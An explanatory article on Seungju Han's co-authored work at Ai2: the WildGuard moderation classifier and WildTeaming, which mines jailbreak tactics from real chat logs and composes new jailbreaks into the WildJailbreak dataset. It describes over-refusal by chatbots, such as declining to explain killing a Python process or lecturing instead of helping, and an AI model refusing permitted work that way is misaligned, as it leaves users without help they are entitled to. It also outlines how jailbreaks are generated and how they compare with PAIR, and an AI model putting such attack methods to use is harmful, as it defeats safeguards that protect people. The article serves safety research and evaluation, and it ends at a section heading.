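# Seungju Han's work on open safety moderation and jailbreak data for language models

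## Who Seungju Han is, and how chatbot moderation worked before 2024

Seungju Han is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. Their work on AI safety focuses on moderation, the automatic checking of what people ask chatbots and what chatbots answer. It consists mainly of two papers from June 2024, which Han co-wrote as an undergraduate visiting the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. WildGuard is an open model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Jailbreaks are rewordings that get a chatbot to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. WildTeaming gathers them from logs of real conversations and turns them into training data.

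### Career and authorship

Han began a degree in electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University in 2017. Han's CV of March 2024 also lists work as a machine-learning engineer at the Seoul company Hyperconnect from April 2019 to August 2022, and as a visiting student at Ai2 from September 2022, advised by the computer scientist Yejin Choi. The Hyperconnect papers are mostly about dialogue, including how to make a chatbot imitate a fictional character from a few lines of speech. At Ai2, Han was first author of NormLens (2023), a set of 10,000 human judgments on 2,000 situations that combine text and images, according to the ACL Anthology's author page *Seungju Han*. Its premise is that context decides whether an act is acceptable, as when someone reads while driving. The models of the time matched people's judgments poorly. Moderation has a similar problem, since a harmless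 request and a dangerous one can share most of their words.

On a 2024 homepage, Han wrote that they would start at Ai2 that September as a "predoctoral young investigator", a position for people preparing for a doctorate, but it is not certain that they did. Two records are consistent with it. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, October 2024) still lists Ai2 as Han's affiliation, and the computer-science bibliography dblp, under *Seungju Han 0002*, dates the affiliation from 2022 to 2024. But an affiliation line can simply reflect where someone did the work, and both records would look the same if Han had only been a visiting student. Han is also missing from the alumni on Ai2's *Predoctoral Young Investigators program* page, though this is weak evidence because the list may be partial. *Retro-Search* (Lu, Han and colleagues, April 2025) lists Han at NVIDIA and Stanford,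 and *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, May 2025) lists them at NVIDIA Research. So if Han did hold the predoctoral post, it was probably for a matter of months.

Stanford University's School of Engineering directory lists Han as a Ph.D. student admitted in autumn 2025. Stanford's profile of Yejin Choi, who has since moved there, includes Han among her doctoral advisees.

Han shares first authorship of *WildGuard* with Kavel Rao of the University of Washington. Han's name comes first in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024), and Rao's comes first in a revised preprint (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), but both versions mark them as co-first authors. Liwei Jiang led the other paper, *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), with Rao and Han as co-second authors.

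Readers know Han's positions on safety mainly through these joint papers. Han's 2024 homepage describes a general interest in "simple, intuitive, and scalable algorithms for teaching large neural networks" and does not single out safety. The arguments about moderation and jailbreaks below therefore belong to the author teams and can't be reliably divided among individual members.

Han did not work on the *KoSBi* dataset (2023), which is by Hwaran Lee, Seokhee Hong, Joonsuk Park, Takyoung Kim, Gunhee Kim and Jung-Woo Ha, of the Korean internet company NAVER, Seoul National University and the University of Richmond. It contains 34,214 pairs of a context and a sentence in Korean, labeled for social bias and covering 72 demographic groups. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the pairs, had language models write several continuations of a context, and kept the one the classifier scored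 as safest. In human evaluation, this filtering reduced biased output by an average of 16.47 percentage points across three models.

### What a moderator has to decide

A guard model, or moderation model, is a classifier that labels prompts to a language model, or the model's responses, as harmful or safe. An operator can put one in front of a chatbot to stop bad requests, or behind it to stop bad answers. Researchers also use such classifiers to grade chatbots in safety tests. Across these uses there are three things one might want to know about an exchange:

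- Is the prompt harmful?
- Is the response harmful?
- Did the model refuse?

The third answer does not follow from the second, because a harmless response is not always a refusal. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. One chatbot explains the command. Another replies that it cannot give instructions for acts of violence. Both replies are harmless, so a tool that looks only for harm gives them the same label, even though only the first chatbot helped the user.

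The second chatbot's mistake is over-refusal, which the papers also call "exaggerated safety". It means declining a benign request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A model can also over-refuse without declining outright. In one example from WildGuard's data, someone asks how to plant ideas in readers' minds through writing, and the model responds with a polite lecture on the ethics of manipulation. The prompt and the response are both harmless, but the person gets no writing advice.

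Prompts also differ in form. A vanilla prompt makes its request directly, while an adversarial prompt disguises it with a jailbreak. Another example from the same data asks for a funny series of posts about the medications a famous footballer might be taking, with a disclaimer that it is all speculation. The underlying request is to speculate about a named person's health. Humour and disclaimers are both jailbreak tactics that a user can add to almost any request.

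A prompt can be adversarial or plain in form, and harmful or benign in content, which gives four kinds. People tend to forget the adversarial benign prompt, such as an elaborate role-play with a fictional character who has no rules that ends with a request for a lentil soup recipe. A guard model that has learned to react to the role-play will block this harmless request. One that has learned to react to alarming words may well let the footballer request through, since that request contains hardly any. To do well on all four kinds, a classifier has to find the underlying request and judge that.

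### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful or compliant answer, so a lower rate means a safer model. For their jailbreak experiments, Jiang and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. An attack that got answers to 40 of them would have an ASR of about 25%. An ASR is reliable only if the responses are judged accurately. In these experiments, another classifier checked whether each response sufficiently addressed the original request.

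ASR is also not enough on its own, because a chatbot that declines everything has a perfect ASR of zero. The refusal-to-answer rate (RTA), the share of prompts that a model declines, reveals this problem. A high RTA is good on harmful prompts but bad on benign ones. Measuring it requires a tool that can recognise a refusal, which is the practical reason for treating the third question separately.

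ASR and RTA describe chatbots. For the classifiers themselves the usual score is F1, which combines precision (of the items flagged, how many were really harmful) and recall (of the harmful items, how many the classifier flagged). It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented test of 100 prompts, 20 are harmful. A classifier flags 25 prompts, 15 of which are harmful, so its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Its F1 is 0.667, which the papers would print as 66.7. The false negative rate, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier calls safe, is 5/20, or 25%. Accuracy is misleadingly high at 85%, since a classifier that called every prompt safe would still be 80% accurate, with an F1 of zero.

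F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. If the same classifier is given 80 harmful and 80 benign prompts and makes errors at the same rates, it flags 60 harmful prompts and 10 benign ones, and its F1 rises to 80. Researchers often build safety tests with about equal numbers of harmful and benign items, whereas an ordinary chatbot service probably sees far more benign prompts than harmful ones. An F1 score is therefore good for comparing tools on one test, but it doesn't predict well how many false alarms an operator will see.

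### The tools of early 2024

Researchers who wanted a moderator in early 2024 had roughly three options.

They could download a guard model. The best known were Meta's Llama Guard and its successor, Llama Guard 2, language models fine-tuned to label prompts and responses. They could send text to the OpenAI Moderation API, a hosted service that returned toxicity labels. Or they could use GPT-4 as a judge by describing the task, pasting in the exchange and asking for a verdict. GPT-4 was a general model, not a moderation tool, so it could be used for any of the three questions.

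Han and colleagues compared these options before building their own, and the table gives the F1 scores. The prompt column averages scores on five public benchmarks. The other two columns use XSTest-Resp, which the team built from human-labeled model answers to XSTest, an existing test for over-refusal.

| Tool | Open weights | Open training data | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
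| Llama Guard | yes | no | 74.4 | 82.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | yes | no | 77.0 | 90.8 | 64.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | no | no | 41.8 | 46.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4 | no | no | 84.6 | 91.3 | 98.1 |

Llama Guard 2 nearly matched GPT-4 at detecting harmful responses but was some way behind at detecting harmful prompts. The public benchmarks probably understate the gap that worried the team. The team sampled 250 harmful and 250 benign adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset produced by WildTeaming, and found that the open tools did much worse on them than on vanilla prompts. The same group made both WildJailbreak and the tool it was about to introduce, so this test is less independent than the public benchmarks, which also show a gap.

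The Moderation API's average score was low, but its results varied widely between benchmarks. It scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own benchmark, ahead of GPT-4, but only 9.6 on the prompts from HarmBench. This is probably because it detects toxic language, and a calmly worded request for dangerous instructions contains none. Jiang and colleagues encountered the same limitation when they used the API to search chat logs for harmful conversations. It sometimes missed subtle prompts, so they also kept conversations in which it had flagged only the response.

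The refusal column is the most lopsided. Llama Guard and the Moderation API have no label for refusal, so for the guard models the team had to infer one, counting a harmful response as compliance and a safe one as refusal. That inference fails in cases like the Python example, which helps explain the column's three low scores. Of the 449 responses in the refusal test, 178 are refusals, so a tool that labelled every response a refusal would reach an F1 of about 57. Llama Guard 2 got only 64.1. On harmful prompts alone, where a safe response usually is a refusal, it scored 85.0.

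Specialised refusal detectors also existed, but they were not very effective. LibrAI-LongFormer-ref, a model built for this task, scored 74.3, and a simple search for stock refusal phrases scored 71.0.

This left GPT-4 as the default judge for anyone who needed all three answers, but Han and colleagues had several objections to depending on it. Every verdict costs money, and one experiment can require many thousands of them. The model behind the interface can change, so scores from different months may not be comparable. The team used one dated version for its own comparison. The labels also depend on the wording of the prompt. The team tried several prompts for GPT-4 and reported the one that worked best, but another laboratory using a different prompt might get different labels from the same model.

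An open guard model would address the first two of these problems, since anyone could run it on their own machines and keep a fixed copy. The team wanted the training data to be open too, so that others could see what the classifier was trained to label as harmful. Of the ten existing tools they catalogued, only Aegis-Guard and BeaverDam had public training data, and neither could label refusals.

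## Collecting jailbreak tactics from real chats and training models on them

The open moderation tools of early 2024 were weakest on adversarial prompts, and the public data for training chatbots had a similar gap. Jiang and colleagues sampled 500 prompts from each of three safety datasets and found about two jailbreak tactics per prompt, compared with more than six in harmful prompts from ordinary users. The companies behind the leading models didn't publish their safety data, even when they published the models' weights. With WildTeaming, the team tried to fill this gap by collecting tactics from chat logs and then having a language model combine them into new jailbreaks.

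### Mining the logs

The team started with single-turn conversations that the OpenAI Moderation API had flagged in two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Many of the prompts were blunt requests. To remove them, the team gave every prompt to Tulu 2 7B, a chatbot with light safety training, and kept only those whose replies Llama Guard judged harmful. The team reasoned that even a model with light safety training would refuse a blunt request, so a prompt that got an answer probably contained a trick. About 16,850 prompts remained. Some blunt requests probably got through, since a model trained on Tulu 2's data answered about a fifth of HarmBench's direct requests.

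The researchers read about 200 of the remaining prompts and listed 35 tactics by hand. They then gave GPT-4 that list and had it go through the whole set. For each prompt, they asked it to extract the underlying request, name the tactics around it, quote the passage where each one appeared, and define any tactic not yet on the list. This gave 105,438 instances of tactics. Tactics with quite different names often had the same definition, so the team grouped them by definition into 5,688 clusters.

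That is far more than the team found in any other source, but the totals are hard to compare because a larger sample will turn up more rare tactics. The team analysed 16,854 prompts from the logs and only 400 from PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method that yielded 162 clusters. The average number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison. It was 6.26 for the logs, 4.64 for PAIR and 6.57 for Do-Anything-Now (DAN), a collection of human-written jailbreak templates. By this measure, real users' prompts are much denser in tactics than the older safety data and about as dense as the templates.

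### Composing new jailbreaks

In the second stage, a general-purpose language model receives a vanilla harmful request and a random selection of tactics, and rewrites the request using them. One classifier then discards rewrites that have drifted off the original topic, and another discards those that are too harmless to be worth testing. If a rewrite is discarded, the process starts again with a new one. In a trial on Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, the filters made no difference to the final attack success rate (ASR), but they cut the average number of attempts before a success from 3.64 to 2.46.

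ASR alone would have been a poor way to judge this method. It counts a request as broken once any attack succeeds, so a method can score highly by finding one trick and repeating it. Someone who wants to repair a model needs to know about as many of its weaknesses as possible. Jiang and colleagues therefore also counted distinct successes. Two attacks count as distinct if their sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, have a similarity below 0.75. ASR@i is the share of requests for which a method finds i distinct successful attacks within 30 tries, and the team averaged it over one to five:

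average = (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5

A method that always finds exactly one successful attack scores 100/5, or 20. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks from human-written ones, scored between 19.4 and 20.0 on the four open models tested, even though its plain attack success rates were about 90%.

PAIR was a stronger competitor. It has a language model write an attack, read the target's reply and revise. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the two methods were nearly equal on plain ASR, at 79.9% for WildTeaming and 78.6% for PAIR. On the averaged measure, WildTeaming scored 60.1 and PAIR 44.9, and the gap was wider on the open models, at 24 to 29 points. The wider gaps on the averaged measure make sense, since PAIR keeps revising an earlier attempt while WildTeaming draws new tactics each time. WildTeaming also included one fixed tactic in every attack, to match an instruction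 that PAIR gives its attacker. Without that tactic, WildTeaming's score in the Vicuna trial fell from 86.8 to 80.5, still well above PAIR's 56.1.

The paper's headline figure, up to 4.6 times as many unique successful attacks, comes from the most favourable comparison. On GPT-4, the averaged score is about a third higher than PAIR's. The measure is also based on differences in text, so two attacks with different stories can count as unique even if they exploit the same weakness. The number of distinct tactics among the successful attacks is closer to what a defender wants to know. On GPT-4 it was 39 for WildTeaming and 29 for PAIR, a modest improvement.

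### The WildJailbreak dataset

The team then used WildTeaming to produce training data. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 pairs of a prompt and a response, in four types.

| Type | Pairs | Source of the prompt | Source of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 risk categories | Refusal by GPT-3.5 |
| Vanilla benign | 50,050 | GPT-4, imitating the look or topic of harmful prompts | Answer by GPT-3.5 |
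| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | WildTeaming applied to the vanilla harmful prompts | The refusal already written for the vanilla version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | WildTeaming applied to the vanilla benign prompts | Answer by GPT-3.5 |

Some of the vanilla benign prompts contain an alarming word but no harmful intent, such as a question about how to exterminate pests in a house. Others ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as how to share a film clip legally. The team told GPT-3.5 to write refusals that explain the problem and suggest alternatives, so that models would not learn to give a bare "no".

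Reusing the refusal from the vanilla version of a harmful prompt for its adversarial version avoids generating a new response, and it probably also helps the model learn. The refusal addresses the underlying request and ignores the role-play or other disguise around it, as the model should.

Despite its name, the dataset contains no conversations from real users. Only the tactics came from the logs. Models wrote the prompts, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may carry those models' style. The generator also drew its tactics from only the 500 most frequent of the 5,688 clusters, so the rarer ones went unused.

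The labels depend on another classifier. To separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the team trained their own, after finding that existing tools made systematic errors on this data. It agreed with human annotators on 90% of vanilla prompts and 81% of adversarial ones. Some of the adversarial prompts in both classes are therefore probably mislabeled. (The team also used WildTeaming's prompts in the training data for WildGuard.)

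### What each type of data does

For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (2023) on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, with 50,000 of each of its four types. The general examples came from Tulu 2's training data. The team removed the refusals from that data because some of them went on to comply with the request. The team then repeated the training with some of the WildJailbreak types left out. Both RTA columns in the table cover benign prompts, so lower is better in every column.

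| Safety data added | Vanilla harmful, HarmBench (ASR) | Vanilla benign, XSTest (RTA) | Adversarial harmful, WildJailbreak (ASR) | Adversarial benign, WildJailbreak (RTA) | DAN jailbreaks (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 8.4 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 66.0 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| Vanilla only | 1.9 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 43.7 |
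| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 54.8 | 44.3 |

When trained only on harmful examples, the model answered almost no adversarial harmful prompts but refused 54.4% of adversarial benign ones. In effect, it had learned to refuse prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding benign examples reduced over-refusal to 1.6%, while ASR rose by only 1.5 points. Out of 250 benign test prompts, the number wrongly refused fell from 136 to 4. The paper also gives the size of this test set as 210, but the percentages fit only 250.

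Training on vanilla prompts alone made the model safe against direct requests but did little against disguised ones, which still had an attack success rate of 57.5%. A model that refuses a harmful request when it is made directly can still fail to recognize it inside a story. Training on adversarial data alone did not fully protect against direct requests either, and the model still answered a fifth of those in HarmBench.

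The differences on XSTest are smaller. The model trained only on harmful examples refused 10.0% of vanilla benign prompts, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four types and 8.4% for the model trained without safety data. Out of 250 prompts, the first model refused only three or four more than the others. In this experiment, the case for including benign look-alikes is therefore very strong for adversarial prompts but weak for vanilla ones. This is probably because the 300,000 general examples already included many ordinary questions with helpful answers, but few or no harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

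Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this independently without mixing in general data. They fine-tuned two safety-trained Llama 3 models on roughly 1,200 of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, paired with safe responses from the models themselves. Refusals of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. This time refusals of plain benign prompts rose too, from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. Adding an equal number of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts lowered refusals of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts to 30–72%, while ASR on WildJailbreak rose by 2 to 6 points. The adversarial benign prompts helped again, but didn't return refusals to their starting level. The near-perfect balance in the original experiment probably depended on the amount of benign data as well as its type.

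The benign examples may have a second benefit, which Jiang and colleagues do not discuss. On DAN jailbreaks, which come from outside WildJailbreak, the model trained only on harmful examples had an ASR of 36.7%, while the model trained on all four types had an ASR of 14.0%, even though it refuses less readily. A model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse based on their style, which doesn't help when a new jailbreak has a different style. Adding benign prompts in the same style means the model has to use the request itself to tell them apart. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the gap, because in a separate run just 2,000 examples of all four types brought ASR on DAN down to 33.7%.

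### How much data, and at what cost

That separate run was part of a test of scale in which the team halved the general data and added 2,000 to 60,000 safety examples. The first 2,000 cut ASR on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts from 72.5% to 9.5%, and 60,000 cut it to 2.3%. Over-refusal of adversarial benign prompts was 8.8% with the smallest set and 3.2% with the largest. ASR on DAN fell more slowly at first and stopped improving earlier, reaching 12.3% with 40,000 examples and 14.3% with 60,000. Adding more vanilla data was no substitute, since 60,000 vanilla examples still left ASR on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts at 57.0%.

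The team concluded that robust safety needs tens of thousands of examples, far more than the 2,000 or so in earlier published experiments. The number needed may depend on what the examples teach. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise the answer they would give, check the summary against a safety policy and then respond. Training on 500 examples in this format worked about as well as training on their full set of 80,000.

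Safety training had little effect on general ability. Compared with the model that had no safety data, the fully trained model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares responses with a reference model's, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. Across nine general benchmarks, three scores rose and six fell, including a drop from 35.0% to 33.0% on school mathematics problems. The team's description of "minimal impact" is fair for a 7B model of that period, though the changes lean slightly downward.

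### Familiar jailbreaks and new ones

The 1.7% ASR is the most impressive number in the paper, but it also needs the most caution because WildTeaming generated both the training data and the test set. The test set's 2,000 harmful prompts start from HarmBench requests that are absent from the training data, but they were disguised through the same process, with tactics from the same 500 clusters. A low score therefore shows that the model can recognise familiar kinds of disguise around unfamiliar requests.

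The test set is also unsuitable for estimating how vulnerable chatbots generally were. The team began with about 12,000 candidates and kept those that broke at least one of several weak models. When they tested 25 chat models from 2023 and early 2024 on the selected prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 14.8% for Llama 3 8B to 76.2% for Mistral 7B, with four versions of GPT-4 between 29.5% and 38.6%. The ranking is informative, but the rates are high partly because the team selected attacks that work. The benign half has a similar limitation. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), which uses 105 of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts to measure over-refusal, notes that they do not represent what users normally ask.

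The gains are smaller on outside benchmarks but still large. The 14.0% on DAN jailbreaks compares with 66.0% for the model without safety data and 49.7% for one trained on Tulu 2's original mix, which includes refusals. On JailbreakTrigger, a set of simple templated jailbreaks, the model refused 86.8% of harmful prompts, up from 60.0%. The 14.0% is a better guide than the 1.7% to how the model would handle jailbreaks from other sources, but it may still be optimistic, because people paste well-known templates into chatbots and some were probably in the logs.

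The team also compared WildJailbreak with older public safety data, but this comparison probably overstates WildJailbreak's advantage. A model trained on a mix of three older sources still answered 66.0% of HarmBench's direct requests. But two of those sources contain pairs of responses in which one is better than the other, and the team used the better one as an example to imitate. As the team notes, a preferred response can still be bad. The result is therefore better evidence about this use of the data than about the data's value for its intended purpose.

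All of these tests use fixed lists of prompts, but a determined attacker reads the refusal and tries again. Cao and colleagues tested this on newer models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildJailbreak and attacked it with several methods, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. Against GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written templates, the share of safe responses rose from 14% to 94%. Against PAIR, which revises its prompts in light of the model's responses, it rose only from 26% to 33%. A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, rated more responses as safe but also showed a modest gain against PAIR, from 58% to 69%. Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and unlike the setup Jiang and colleagues recommend, theirs used WildJailbreak without any general data. This training also lowered the model's average on three reasoning benchmarks from 61.9% to 54.5%. Even so, the large difference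 between the two attacks suggests that training on many known disguises protects well against similar ones but much less against an attacker who adapts.

### Should jailbreak data be public?

On 28 June 2024, Nouha Dziri, one of the paper's co-authors, announced the release of WildTeaming's code, the WildJailbreak dataset and two safety-trained models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024). One objection is that the release helps attackers, because the dataset contains more than 80,000 ready-made jailbreaks and the code can produce more for any request without access to the target model's internals. In the team's own tests, the method worked against GPT-4 on four out of five HarmBench requests.

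Jiang and colleagues accept that the material can elicit harmful responses. They planned to put the dataset behind a content warning and terms of use, and to give access only to researchers with a valid reason. They did not mention the code in that plan, and Ai2 put it on GitHub. Their main defence is that the release has a small "marginal risk", the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. They judged that faster progress in safety research far outweighs this risk, but they did not try to measure either.

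Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) argues that when outside researchers report jailbreaks in closed models, the companies respond with undocumented fixes for one behaviour at a time, so nobody else learns which fixes worked. With open data, models and tests, any laboratory can build on the results, as Gupta and colleagues did when they reused WildJailbreak's benign prompts.

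The experiments support the marginal-risk argument more strongly than its authors claim. The tactics were already in public chat logs, and PAIR already had almost the same plain ASR on GPT-4. Someone who wants one harmful answer needs only one attack that works, so WildTeaming offered that person little new. Its main advantage was finding many different attacks, which is more useful to someone repairing a model. An attacker would also benefit from the variety if a developer blocked the first few jailbreaks, and developers can't update copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

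## WildGuard: one open model for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals

WildGuard, which the same group released alongside WildTeaming, is a guard model that answers all three moderation questions about an exchange at once.

The argument for a separate refusal label is based on exchanges like the one about killing a Python process. Dziri points out that safety benchmarks also need different labels, since HarmBench tests for harmful responses and XSTest for refusals. Merging the labels into a single safe-or-unsafe verdict loses information, a problem *CourtGuard* (2026) describes in tools that give only one verdict. For example, if someone asks for help with fraud and the chatbot declines, the prompt is harmful but the response is not, so neither verdict fits the whole exchange.

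### What counts as a refusal

Han and colleagues defined a refusal for their annotators as a response that declines outright, steers the user toward something else without answering, or carries out part of a request and declines the rest. They call this last kind a selective refusal.

Five other kinds of response can look like refusals but count as compliance. A model may refuse and then answer anyway, surround its answer with warnings, or hide the answer in a story. It may misunderstand the request, as when someone asks how to make a bomb and gets instructions for a bath bomb. Or it may correct a false assumption, for example by explaining that Captain America has no social security number because he is fictional.

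Under the rule on selective refusals, a chatbot that completes four harmless tasks and wrongly declines a fifth gets the same label as one that declines all five. The rule is useful for finding every case of over-refusal, but the refusal rate doesn't show how much help the user received.

### Building the training data

WildGuardTrain, the training set, has 86,759 items. The paper describes four sources: synthetic adversarial prompts, synthetic vanilla prompts, prompts from real chats, and prompts that annotators wrote for earlier safety datasets. The table lists one group of synthetic items, the hard cases, separately.

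| Source | Prompts alone | Prompts with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic adversarial | 22,700 | 17,656 |
| Synthetic vanilla | 13,537 | 17,986 |
| Hard cases written with GPT-4 | 1,167 | 2,334 |
| Earlier annotator-written datasets | 9,491 | 0 |
| Real chats | 1,888 | 0 |

About 87% of the items are synthetic, and only 2% come from real chats. The labels on the real chats are also questionable, because the team took them from the OpenAI Moderation API, which performed poorly in the team's own comparison.

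The synthetic harmful prompts cover 13 kinds of risk in four broad groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Privacy includes copyright violations, and malicious uses range from cyberattacks to encouraging over-reliance on a chatbot in a mental health crisis. For each kind of risk, the researchers listed narrow topics by hand, such as body shaming under social stereotypes, and asked GPT-4 for specific, realistic requests on each one. GPT-4 also wrote harmless look-alikes, such as a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. WildTeaming then turned harmful and harmless prompts into adversarial versions.

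Next, the team used eight language models to collect a refusal and a compliant response for each of 17,821 synthetic prompts. Models often declined even the harmless prompts, so the team added a sentence to the request: "This request is nuanced but not harmful, so please comply." The team used a similar sentence to request refusals. Because each prompt appears with both kinds of response, a classifier can't predict the refusal label from the prompt alone.

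An early version of the classifier made mistakes on certain responses, mostly ones that comply but include caveats or warnings. The team had GPT-4 write more examples of these, along with matching refusals. In some, the chatbot misreads a figure of speech, warns the user about it and then helps anyway. In others, the chatbot declines just one of a list of tasks. A classifier that relies on phrases like "I'm sorry" would get many of these wrong.

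### How reliable the labels are

GPT-4 labeled the synthetic responses, and the team moved items whose labels did not match the intended type. To check GPT-4's work, the team had people label a sample of 500 items. For the test set, WildGuardTest, three annotators labeled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. (The paper's larger figure of 5,299 test items counts the labels for each question separately.)

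| Question | GPT-4's agreement with the human vote, training sample | Agreement among annotators, test set (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 92% | 0.55 |
| Is the response harmful? | 82% | 0.50 |
| Is the response a refusal? | 95% | 0.72 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

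A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Response harm has the lowest figure in both columns, so WildGuard's training and test labels are least certain for this task.

A rough calculation converts the annotators' agreement into an F1 score. If two annotators each call a share *p* of responses harmful, the F1 of one measured against the other is kappa + (1 − kappa) × *p*. About 17% of the test responses are harmful, which gives an F1 of about 58 out of 100. The same calculation gives about 76 for prompt harm and 81 for refusal. A classifier can score higher because the final labels are majority votes, which are more reliable than one person's labels. But a gap of one or two points in response harm is weak evidence that one tool is better than another.

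The team also reviewed the test items on which GPT-4's label differed from the annotators' vote. This probably removed some errors, but any corrections could only move the labels toward GPT-4's. The test may therefore slightly favour GPT-4 and WildGuard, which was trained on GPT-4's labels.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports another gap in the training labels. Every refusal of a harmful prompt in WildGuardMix, the combined training and test data, is labelled "harmless". This may be because the WildGuard team's standard instructions had GPT-4 judge whether a response was harmful only if it was not a refusal. A selective refusal could still contain harmful material, but a classifier trained on this data would see no examples labelled that way.

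### Training and results

The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, to read an exchange and write out whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. When there is only a prompt, the model writes "N/A" for the two questions about the response. Training took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, so a university laboratory could repeat it.

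The choice of base model made little difference. Llama Guard 2, which Meta built on Llama 3 8B, scored 70.9 for prompt harm on WildGuardTest. When the WildGuard team trained the same base model on WildGuardTrain, it scored 88.6. The training data therefore accounts for most of the gap, although part of WildGuardTrain's advantage is that it follows the same definition of harm as the test.

The table gives F1 scores on WildGuardTest. The last row takes the best earlier open model for each column.

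| Tool | Harmful prompts | Adversarial prompts only | Harmful responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 | 87.9 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.9 | 46.1 | 66.5 | 53.8 |
| Best earlier open model | 78.5 (Aegis-Guard) | 74.5 (Aegis-Guard) | 76.8 (MD-Judge) | 73.1 (HarmBench classifier) |

WildGuard improves on earlier open models most clearly in classifying adversarial prompts and detecting refusals. It matches MD-Judge, an open classifier for responses, at detecting harmful responses. Overall it is close to GPT-4, slightly ahead on prompts and behind on refusals. The team lacked the resources to train each version more than once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between runs.

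These scores are easier to interpret than the paper's headline percentages, which mix a relative gain with a difference in points. The 26.4% improvement in refusal detection is relative, from a specialised refusal detector's 70.1 to WildGuard's 88.6. The 3.9% advantage over GPT-4 on adversarial prompts is a difference in points, from 81.6 to 85.5. Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* gives these gains as 25.3% and 4.8%.

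An F1 of 75.4 also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. When Feng and colleagues ran WildGuard on the same test, they got a similar F1 of 75.9, with a recall of 67.4%, so it missed about a third of the harmful responses. Those figures imply a precision of about 87%, meaning most of the responses it flagged were harmful, so missed harm is the bigger problem for an operator.

The paper's only other test of refusal detection is XSTest-Resp, whose responses came from the same eight models. (The main text lists 368 of these responses as harmful and 78 as benign, but the appendix reverses the two counts. The appendix must be right, since only 271 of the responses in the refusal test comply.) WildGuard scored 92.8 on refusals, compared with 74.3 for the best earlier open tool and 98.1 for GPT-4. The test is not fully independent, because the team modeled many of WildGuard's hard training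 cases on the early classifier's errors with XSTest-style prompts.

A later check by other researchers supports the result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses WildGuard to measure refusal rates, compared WildGuard's labels with those of three human annotators on XSTest responses. It reports that WildGuard agreed with the majority of annotators on 89.5% of the responses and did better than a search for stock phrases. The paper attributes the disagreements to ambiguous responses that comply only in part, where the label depends most on how refusal is defined.

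### What each source of data adds

The team retrained the classifier several times, leaving out one source of training data each time. Without the synthetic adversarial data, F1 on adversarial prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. Refusal detection barely changed, falling from 88.6 to 87.6 on WildGuardTest and rising slightly on XSTest-Resp. The adversarial data therefore helps mainly with adversarial prompts, as the team intended. Some of the drop may come from having less training data, since this source makes up nearly half of the training set.

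Removing just 1,888 real chat prompts from the training data lowered F1 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, from 70.8 to 60.5. The amount of data removed can't explain this drop. Since such a small sample helped this much, more real chats might have helped further.

The team also compared WildGuard with three separate models, each trained on one task. WildGuard averaged 82.4 on public benchmarks for response harm, while the model trained only on that task averaged 76.4. On prompt harm, WildGuard and the single-task model scored about the same. An operator who needs all three tasks therefore loses little or nothing by running one model.

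### WildGuard as a filter

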